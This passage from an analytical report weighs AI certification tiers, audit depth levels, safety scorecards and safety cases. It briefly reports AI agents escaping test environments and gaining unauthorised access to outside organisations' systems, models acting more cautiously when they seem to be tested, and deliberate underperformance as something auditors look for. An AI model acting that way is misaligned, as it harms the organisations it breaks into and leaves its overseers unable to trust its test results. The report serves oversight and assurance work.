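The Gujarat experiment measured the effect of better auditing on pollution itself. Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, attempted something similar for information security, using audits of public companies' accounts. These auditors test who can access the systems that hold financial data, which often hold customer records too, though they are not looking for security flaws as such.

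Companies with better auditors had fewer breaches, but this may be because well-run companies hire better auditors. Liu therefore used the dates when the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of American public companies, first inspected each audit firm. Inspectors examine, among other things, how well the firm tests its clients' IT controls. After a firm's first inspection, its clients became less likely to suffer a breach, compared with clients of firms the PCAOB had not yet inspected.

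The study also found that after one of an auditor's clients suffered a breach, the auditor's other clients had fewer breaches, although this benefit took at least two years to appear. Clients in other states benefited too, which makes it less likely that the improvement came merely from hearing about the breach from neighbours.

Liu's evidence is observational, like the before-and-after studies of ISO certificates. But if better audits also helped companies notice breaches, the true benefit would be larger than Liu found.

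Liu's result suggests that audit quality can affect security even if the requirements stay the same. The reduction was larger at companies with strong internal controls, so a good audit seems to complement competent management more than replace it. Liu did not study SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates, whose auditors work under different oversight. The AICPA's new instructions for peer reviewers could have a similar effect if reviewers examine the tests.

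### How errors add up in a score

A single false finding is a small matter, but a tier combines dozens or hundreds of them. Suppose an assessor never fails a requirement that a company meets, but passes a share f of those it does not meet. The expected score is then

reported count = requirements met + f × requirements not met

If assessors were as lenient as the Gujarat auditors under the old system, with f (the share of unmet requirements marked as met) at 65%, two vendors that actually meet 90 and 50 of 100 requirements would score about 97 and 83. The true gap of 40 points would shrink to 14. With f at 14%, as under the reformed system, they would score about 91 and 57. Lenient assessment raises the scores of the weakest companies most, because they have the most unmet requirements to overlook.

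A longer list of requirements does not correct for lenient assessors, because every lenient error raises the score. Careless errors, by contrast, go in both directions and largely cancel out. If an assessor gets 5% of 100 findings wrong at random, the score of a vendor that meets half the requirements will typically be off by about two points.

A scheme that makes every requirement mandatory is less vulnerable if the assessor's errors are independent, because a vendor with three gaps passes only if the assessor misses all three. The chance of that is 0.65³, or 27%, when f is 65%, and 0.3% when f is 14%. But an assessor who wants to keep a client won't overlook one gap and report the next, so the real chance could be much higher.

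Leniency matters most near a pass mark. Suppose a scheme requires 88 points, ten companies deserve each possible score, and assessors will overlook up to three one-point gaps to get a client through. The 30 companies that deserve 85, 86 or 87 all receive an 88. Every score above 88 is correct, but three quarters of the 40 companies reported at 88 should have failed. Among all the companies that passed, the share that should have failed is only about 12%. A buyer in such a scheme therefore has good reason to distrust a score that just clears the mark.

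This reasoning holds if assessors alter their findings slightly, but if they invent findings, a company can fall far short of the standard and still pass. Many of the Gujarat plants with reported readings just inside the limit were in fact well above it, and MORSECORP's true score was 246 points below the one it claimed. A scheme owner that rechecked only borderline cases would have missed MORSECORP, whose claimed score of 104 was well above 88.

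Rechecking a random sample of all certified companies would catch both kinds of error and show how common they are. If 10 of 100 rechecked companies turned out not to deserve their tier, the true share would probably lie between 5% and 18%. That range is wide, but buyers would learn more about the tier from it than from the number of requirements behind the tier.

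## Evidence from AI companies and systems

Rechecking audits can show whether companies deserve their tiers, but not whether companies that deserve higher tiers cause less harm. To test this for AI, researchers would need scores for many companies or systems and a record of what later went wrong at each. Several organisations publish scores for AI companies, but records of harm are much less complete.

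### One hundred indicators of transparency

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Each company received one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfied. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

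The indicators mostly concern what a company discloses. A company earns one point for publishing how much water its final training run used, and one for publishing how well its safeguards work. Only 15 of the 100 indicators are in the groups on risks and measures against them. Two companies' scores could therefore differ by 60 points even if both were equally open about the matters that worry a retailer.

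Almost any set of weights would put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, because Anthropic disclosed enough to satisfy all but two of the indicators that OpenAI satisfied, and some that OpenAI did not. The two exceptions concern data retention and a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws.

Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional score, and the companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. This raised the average score by 9.71 points, from about 31, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Most companies' final scores were between 26 and 46, so the average gain was about half the width of that range. The final scores are probably more accurate than the provisional ones, because graders do overlook things. But companies have no reason to point out mistakes in their favour, so the corrections mostly raise scores.

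The scores also depended on the effort put into finding information. Seven companies wrote their own transparency reports, and Wan and colleagues searched for information on the other six. An AI agent repeated this search and, for an average of 13 indicators per company, found relevant information that the human team had missed. Wan and colleagues added it to the reports before scoring, but a less thorough team would have given the same companies lower scores.

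Comparisons between years are even less reliable. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues interpret as a decline in transparency. But 55 of the 100 indicators were new in 2025, only nine were unchanged, and some of the revised ones were deliberately stricter. Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. It is unclear how much of the 17-point fall comes from such changes and how much from a harder test.

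### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety more directly. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, so the result is closer to an auditor's overall judgment than to a count.

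The number of indicators in a domain still affects how much each one counts. There are ten on information sharing but only four on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies say how they will handle severe risks. If the domains count equally, a typical indicator on safety frameworks has two and a half times the weight of one on information sharing.

| Company | Overall score | Grade for safety frameworks | Published a framework? | Answered the institute's survey? |
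|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D− | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | Not a full one | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the grades rest largely on public documents, research and news reports, supplemented by the survey. The five companies that answered the survey are the top five in the ranking. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be one in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, or the answers may have supplied evidence that raised their grades. Taking part in the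 survey is also one of the 37 indicators. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to mean anything.

### Why the scores are hard to compare with incidents

Neither index checks its scores against later incidents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* warns that the institute's scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production. It recommends the index more for judging how a vendor is governed than for ranking products.

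Comparing the scores with past incidents would be partly circular. The Future of Life Institute added an indicator in this edition for major safety incidents and how companies respond to them, so a company's record already affects its grade. The transparency index has a similar problem because it gives points for disclosing security incidents and misuse. A company that discloses more gets a higher score and also has more known incidents, like the companies in the S&P Global study. A fair test would leave out these indicators and use only incidents that happened after the scores were published.

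A comparison of harm between companies would also have to allow for how much people use each company's products. The institute notes that families have sued leading companies, including OpenAI and Google, over suicides that they attribute in part to chatbots. A company with a hundred times as many users as a rival would face more such claims even if its chatbot were somewhat safer. Researchers would need the number of incidents per user or per conversation, but Wan and colleagues found that usage is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

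The small number of companies also makes a relationship between score and incident rate hard to detect. With nine companies, the correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and with 13 it has to reach about 0.55. The best correlation for equal weights in Dawes's comparisons was 0.60, for predicting students' grades. If a scorecard predicted incidents that well across nine companies, the correlation would probably still not be statistically significant.

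More access to companies would help with some of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits based on confidential information, says that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. Public documents rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that sell or carry out assessments, including AIUC, and so have an interest in more auditing, but the point about missing information still seems right.

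### The same tick for unequal protection

The institute's grades for safety frameworks suggest that a framework's content matters far more than its existence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one, so they would all get the same point on a checklist that only recorded whether a framework existed. Yet their grades range from B− to D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published a framework, each got a D−, only one step below xAI.

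The experts' criticisms explain the range. They found no procedure at xAI that links a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. A threshold that triggers no action does little to lower risk, though it may well satisfy an item that requires thresholds. Updating a framework doesn't necessarily lower risk either. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approach a dangerous limit. A company that publishes such a revision still has an up-to-date framework.

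These grades are judgments of documents and stated practices, and a well-written framework can fail when a company has to act on it. Technical safeguards are easier to test because people can measure how often they work.

Suppose two vendors each have an input filter, which screens messages before they reach the agent. One filter stops 90% of hostile messages and the other stops 99.9%. An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one message past the first filter and about a 5% chance with the second. A scheme that counts controls gives each vendor one point for having a filter, and may give the vendor with the weaker filter a second point if it also has a written filtering policy.

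Asking companies to test their safeguards does not solve the problem unless the results affect their scores. The transparency index has one indicator for listing the safeguards in a model, another for measuring and publishing their effect, and a third for letting outsiders reproduce the measurement. A company that satisfies all three gives buyers useful information, but the indicators set no minimum effect, so a company could earn all three points even if its results showed that its safeguards were weak. That is reasonable for an index that measures openness, but a certification tier that used the same indicators would mislead buyers.

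A total number of tests also doesn't show how many addressed each risk. The more than 900 AIUC-1 tests at KPMG (2026) covered hallucinations, high-risk subjects, content safety and hostile instructions. If 200 of them concerned hostile instructions and every attempt failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. To support a claim that the filter stops 99.9% of hostile instructions, testers would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. A buyer therefore has to ask how many tests addressed the failure it is worried about.

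### Incidents at a company with several certificates

In October 2026, researchers from the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into business systems at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They were working under a programme in which Anthropic lets outsiders test its systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported that the agents got in within 12 hours through other companies' sales, human resources and IT software. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

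Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had limited access but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (a model's trained parameters). It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

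凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, cites Anthropic as saying that Cathedral spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the business tools only after failing. The systems Cathedral reached also held some customers' business contact details and basic account records. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post and thought that the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, although many companies struggle with this.

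Anthropic held several certificates at the time. Its support pages list ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) dates the ISO/IEC 42001 entry to October 2025. ISO management-system certificates normally run for three years, so this certificate was very probably still in force. Anthropic also held a Level 2 certificate under a Texas scheme for cloud services, valid from April 2026 to April 2029.

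The systems that Cathedral entered seem to lie outside the services that Texas certified. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) describes two services, Claude for Enterprise and the platform for software developers, and places both in a production environment that an auditor had assessed for SOC 2. It does not mention tools for sales, human resources or IT. Anthropic says the intrusion did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, which are central to the certified services.

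The scope of the ISO certificates is less clear. Anthropic's list links them to its commercial products, but the registry entry gives no scope, so a buyer would have to ask Anthropic for the scope statements. Even a certificate limited to those products could be relevant, because ISO 27001 also addresses security risks from suppliers, and the exposed records included customers' account details.

A customer could easily have assumed that the certificates covered the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging an organisation by one component in isolation, and recommend that auditors also look at information security across the company and at AI systems it uses only internally.

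Another incident at Anthropic illustrates why internal systems and suppliers matter. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group of users had gained access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, reportedly with the credentials of someone who worked for an outside contractor. The group had also used information from the breach at Mercor, the company in the lawsuit over Delve's audits. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had affected its own systems.

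In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during internal security tests. Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing* reports that a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem, so a company that had not done such a review would have reported none.

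The July incidents can be counted as about one in 47,000 test runs, a tiny rate, or as three affected organisations in one year at one company. The October case is equally hard to classify, because one researcher might exclude it as an authorised test while another would include it because outsiders read confidential data. A study of certificates has to decide what to count before looking at the results.

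None of this shows that Anthropic's certificates are worthless, or that it did not deserve first place in the AI Safety Index. As with SOC 2 reports, incidents at certified companies are weak evidence about the value of certification unless they are compared with the incident rate at similar uncertified companies.

### How many systems it takes to validate a tier

Suppose 4% of systems in a lower tier have a serious incident each year, compared with 2% in a higher tier. The number of systems that researchers must follow in each tier for a year is

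n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the incident rates in the two tiers, and n is the number of systems needed in each tier. The value 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 4% in the lower tier and 2% in the higher one, n is about 1,140, or 2,280 systems in all. Researchers would expect about 46 incidents in the lower tier and 23 in the higher one.

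The number depends heavily on how much the tiers differ and on how common incidents are.

| Yearly incident rate in the lower tier | Yearly incident rate in the higher tier | Systems needed in each tier |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 420 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 4% | 2% | 1,140 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,670 |
| 4% | 3% | 5,300 |

Adding tiers to a scheme makes its promises much harder to verify, because the differences between tiers are smaller and detecting them takes much more data. If the rates in three tiers are 4%, 3% and 2%, checking both differences requires data from more than 14,000 systems.

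These figures assume that researchers learn of every incident. If they learn of only half in each tier, the observed rates are 2% and 1%, and the study needs about 2,300 systems per tier. If companies in the higher tier detect and report 80% of their incidents and those in the lower tier 40%, both tiers have an observed rate of 1.6%, and no sample, however large, could reveal that the higher tier has half the risk of the lower.

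The formula also treats incidents as independent, which is doubtful for AI agents because many of them run on the same few models. A flaw in one model could cause incidents at many vendors at once. If agents in different tiers ran on different models, researchers might mistake a difference between models for an effect of certification. Comparing agents that run on the same model but belong to different tiers would avoid this.

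Far fewer certificates are known to exist than such a study needs. In its August 2026 announcement, KPMG named four other holders of an AIUC-1 certificate (Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable) and referred to more without giving a total. Counting KPMG itself and Alpharun, which appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's registry, that makes six. The true number is higher, but even 50 times as many would be 300, about a quarter of what one group requires. Because AIUC-1 has no tiers, researchers would have to compare certified agents with similar uncertified ones, whose incidents may go unrecorded.

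A small study could easily give a misleading result. If 100 certified agents each had a 2% risk of an incident and 100 uncertified agents each had a 4% risk, the expected numbers of incidents would be two and four. There would still be about a 27% chance that the certified group had at least as many incidents as the uncertified group.

Following agents for longer would provide more data, since 380 agents observed for three years provide about as much as 1,140 observed for one, but after three years an agent may have little in common with the one the auditor assessed. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model or the software around it can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks.

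Counting more frequent events would probably work better. If 40% of agents in the lower tier and 20% in the higher tier had a minor incident each year, such as a wrongly issued refund, about 80 agents per tier would be enough to detect the difference. The result would apply to serious incidents only if the same controls prevent both kinds. That is plausible for refunds but less so for a targeted attack.

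AIUC is well placed to collect such data because it both certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, so it could compare claims with its assessment findings. But it has a commercial interest in a favourable result, so outside researchers should have access to the records and agree on the definition of an incident beforehand.

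## AI assurance levels based on audit depth, adversaries or failure rates

Until there is enough incident data, a scheme owner can't show that AI systems that meet more requirements cause less harm. It can instead base levels on how thoroughly an auditor examined the system, how strong an attacker the system can withstand, or how often it fails. A company can also forgo levels and present an argument that its system is safe enough.

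### How thoroughly the auditor looked

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies, whose systems are at most a year behind the most capable ones. At higher levels, the auditor spends longer, sees more confidential information and takes less on trust.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
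|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the inside of key systems; samples of training logs; incident records; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
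| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

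Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the system and interviews a few key people. At AAL-2, it also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests, looks for models that deliberately underperform, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, the auditor reviews major decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, several teams work independently, take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and offer bounties to whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

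These levels grade confidence in an auditor's conclusions, not safety. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who sees "AAL-3" on a company's website knows how thorough the audit was but still has to read its conclusions. Companies can fix problems before the auditor publishes, so most published conclusions will probably be favourable, and buyers may easily mistake the level for a safety rating.

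Greater confidence is still worth paying for. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of containing a serious flaw. A clean result from a short audit that would find such a flaw 40% of the time lowers that chance to about 20%. A clean result from a longer audit that would find it 90% of the time lowers the chance to about 4%.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, base their evaluation levels on how rigorously an evaluator examined a product. A higher level does not by itself mean the product is more secure.

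It is unclear whether anybody has completed an AAL-2 audit. The closest candidate is the pilot described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. The pilot assessed companies instead of single models, which fits AAL-2. To qualify, it would also need to have included interviews across several departments, some continuous monitoring and repeats of the companies' own tests. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the depth of access allowed METR to state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage announced plans for pilot audits by AVERI, a new think tank that does not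 otherwise aim to be an auditor.

Even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks, but some important inquiries have been much shorter. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

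### Does a deeper audit find more?

The AALs specify what goes into an audit, on the assumption that more access and time will reveal more flaws. There is some evidence for this. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Their own experiments gave more mixed results. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, number of queries and access to a model's internal workings. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in detecting whether a developer had reported false outputs. In detecting lies by four large language models, access to a first internal layer was crucial but access to further layers was not, and more access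 did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

These simulated auditors are far simpler than a team of people, but the results suggest that an auditor who cannot see inside a model may sometimes compensate by running more tests. A single scale of depth does not capture this trade-off. A more direct check on the AALs would be to plant known flaws in a system and record what share of them auditors find at each level.

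The form of access matters too. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. Yet auditors who work alongside a company's staff for years may find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An AAL-3 audit would carry more of that risk than a three-week visit.

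*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive in the literature. It adds that nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand what they are building. This omission may become serious as AI systems do more of the research.

### How strong an attacker the system withstands

A level can instead name the attacker a system should withstand, as the Essential Eight levels do. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five such security levels for protecting AI model weights. Buyers can compare a level with the attackers they expect. A retailer whose shoppers may try to get refunds they are not owed needs much less protection than a developer facing a foreign intelligence service that wants to steal its model.

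The assurance level has to cover every way into a company's systems, because attackers will use the weakest. Brundage and colleagues describe companies that protect their public product well but leave their training infrastructure or model weights more exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies.

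Claims that a system resists weak attackers are the easiest to check. A laboratory can pay two competent testers to attack an agent for ten days and then report whether they got in, but it cannot run the same test with a hostile intelligence service. At the higher levels, assessors therefore have to rely on a list of safeguards that experts believe would stop such an attacker, as they do for the Essential Eight.

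Attackers also improve. If AI agents let an amateur do in a day what used to take a skilled team a month, a system that could withstand amateurs last year may no longer do so, even if it hasn't changed. A useful assurance level would therefore state its date and the time, money and tools the attacker is assumed to have. It would still not cover failures that need no attacker, such as an agent inventing a refund policy for an honest shopper.

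### How often the system fails

IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems, sets a target probability of failure for each safety integrity level. A retailer could use a figure like this directly for its AI agent. If the agent handles 20,000 conversations a month and makes a serious error in one of every 100,000, the retailer should expect about one serious error every five months.

Such a low rate is difficult to demonstrate. If an agent makes no errors in n independent conversations, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. A target of one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 conversations without a serious error, which would take this retailer fifteen months. If the vendor replaces the underlying model after three months, the 60,000 conversations so far show only that the old model's rate is below about one in 20,000, and the count has to start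 again for the new model.

The measured error rate also depends on how many errors reviewers notice. If they catch only half, 300,000 conversations with no recorded errors support an upper limit of one error in 50,000. Simulated conversations would produce data faster, but only people who know what shoppers will ask can make them realistic, and attackers will look for messages that the simulation left out.

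A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. If an agent is more careful with testers than with shoppers, tests will underestimate its failure rate. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the problem harder to detect.

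Failure rates are more useful for the predictable parts of a system. For example, a payment program that rejects refunds above a fixed amount is ordinary software, so engineers can check its rule far more thoroughly than they can check a language model's judgment.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim about risk and has to connect each control to that claim. For example, a vendor might claim that manipulated refunds can cost the retailer at most 2,000 euros a day. It would argue that the payment program, which runs outside the language model, pays out no more than that amount per day without a person's approval. The claim then holds even if every shopper manipulates the agent.

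The vendor may also train its staff and filter the agent's replies, but neither control supports this claim, so neither belongs in the argument, even if both would earn points in a count. The argument also makes weak points easier to find. For example, a retailer can ask who can raise the limit and whether the person who approves further refunds reads the requests.

The main objection to safety cases is that they invite one-sided argument. The company knows which conclusion it wants, so it may collect the evidence in favour and leave out the rest. A skilled writer can also make a weak case look convincing. Supporters can reply that an outsider should try to refute the case, and that this is easier with a written argument than with a score of 44 out of 50, because a critic can dispute particular steps in the reasoning, which a score doesn't show.

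METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how this can work. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and thought that it generally represented the evidence clearly. In another report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. That finding does not prove that the risk is high, but it gave readers good reason not to rely on the report.

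This remedy works only if reviewers can see the evidence and publish what they think. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), which cites two people familiar with the discussions, Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish. Both companies had publicly supported editorial independence for evaluators. Their fear of losing trade secrets is legitimate, but that information can be important for judging a model's risk.

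Safety cases are also hard to compare because each vendor can argue for a different claim. A retailer can avoid this by writing one claim and asking every vendor to support it.

### Repairing a count

A scheme owner who wants to keep a points total can correct some of its faults, most simply by making the most important requirements mandatory, as CMMC Level 2 does.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) goes further. It rates each stage of an AI system's life cycle and, like the Essential Eight, uses the lowest rating as the overall one. A stage receives 1 if the assessor had inadequate access, 2 if it falls short of baseline expectations, 3 if it meets them, and 4 if it also follows best practice. Refusing access earns the lowest rating, so a company cannot improve its result by hiding a bad stage. However, a buyer who sees only an overall 1 cannot tell whether the hidden stage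 is dangerous or merely confidential.

Data on insurance claims and incidents could provide better weights. If 4% of vendors without a control have an insurance claim each year and 2% of similar vendors with it do, the logarithmic rule from the theory section gives the control ln(4/2), or 0.69 points. A control that lowers claims from 4% to 3.8% earns 0.05 points. These weights are only as reliable as the comparison between vendors, and AI schemes have few incidents to compare. A sensible approach would be to start with equal weights, adjust them gradually as data accumulate, and recheck them once companies begin to pursue the controls worth the most points.

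A scheme can use a performance test as a gate, so that an agent that fails it cannot earn a tier however many points it has. A longer test can pass more good agents without making it easier for bad ones to pass. Suppose a scheme wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of hostile messages succeed. It could send 300 messages and allow no successes, but an agent with a true rate of 0.3% would fail this test about 59% of the time. If the scheme instead sends 1,000 messages and allows up to four successes, that agent passes about 82% of the time, while an agent with a true rate of 1% passes only about 3% of the time.

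Vendors must not be able to train their agents on the test messages. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding recognisable marker data to test sets so auditors can detect whether a model has learned from them.

A certificate can also lapse when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system. A material change would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody reviews it. Testing at fixed intervals is a poor substitute. If a vendor makes material changes at random times, every six weeks on average, and an assessor tests the system every thirteen weeks, the latest test applies to the current version only about 41% of the time.

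Having certificates expire when an AI system changes would solve this problem, but there is no consensus on which changes are material. Treating every edited prompt as material would make certification unaffordable, while ignoring small edits could let through one that disables a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change, perhaps with annual reviews of governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of the system's behaviour.

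### Who pays the assessor, and who qualifies

None of these fixes helps much if the assessor wants to please the company. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became far more truthful under a package of changes that included random assignment and central payment. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. They wanted progress towards such payment models by the end of 2026, but Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

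The small number of frontier companies makes it harder for auditors to be independent. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. An auditor that earned equal fees from all nine companies in the AI Safety Index, and had no other income, would receive 11% from each. With only five as clients, it would receive 20% from each. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators and make them more independent.

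Rules on who may assess AI companies are also still developing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could both comply with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and could benefit from stricter qualifications. If developers had to publish the AI assurance level (AAL) of each assessment, buyers could see some of the difference.

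AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets baseline conditions for independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the standard does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

The British government has approached the problem by trying to build a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It projected that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, or growth of about 30% a year. Independent assessors are still a fairly small part of the market, and the roadmap sets out actions to support them and discusses ways to promote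 quality. Growth alone would not show that the assessments are good, since lenient auditors can find customers too. The Starmer government, which published the roadmap, left office in 2026, so its successor is responsible for carrying out the plan.

### One agent, three assessments

Vendor F, another invented company, sells a customer-service agent to the retailer with 20,000 conversations a month. In about 100 of them, a shopper tries to talk the agent into an improper refund, worth 80 euros on average.

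Vendor F meets 44 of a scheme's 50 requirements and receives the Gold tier, which starts at 40. The retailer learns that the vendor has adopted many safeguards, but the six missing ones may be the ones that protect refunds.

An independent laboratory then spends three weeks on a limited audit modelled on AAL-1. The audit would be worthwhile here only if it cost far less than the estimate for a frontier company. The laboratory makes 600 attempts to obtain an improper refund, and three succeed. The measured success rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 1.3%. If real shoppers are no more skilful than the testers and use the same version that the laboratory tested, the retailer should expect to lose about 40 euros a month, or about 100 at the upper limit.

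Finally, the vendor presents its safety case for the limit of 2,000 euros a day, and the laboratory confirms that the payment program enforces it. Even if somebody shares a trick online that always works, the retailer can lose at most 2,000 euros a day until it notices, as long as nobody carelessly approves further refunds.

| Assessment | Result | What the retailer learns about improper refunds | Main uncertainty |
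|---|---|---|---|
| Count-based tier | Gold, with 44 of 50 requirements | Almost nothing | Which six requirements the vendor misses |
| Limited audit | 3 successes in 600 attempts | An expected loss of about 40 euros a month | Whether real attackers are better than the testers |
| Safety case | A tested limit on payments | A maximum loss of 2,000 euros a day | Whether the person approving further refunds is careful |

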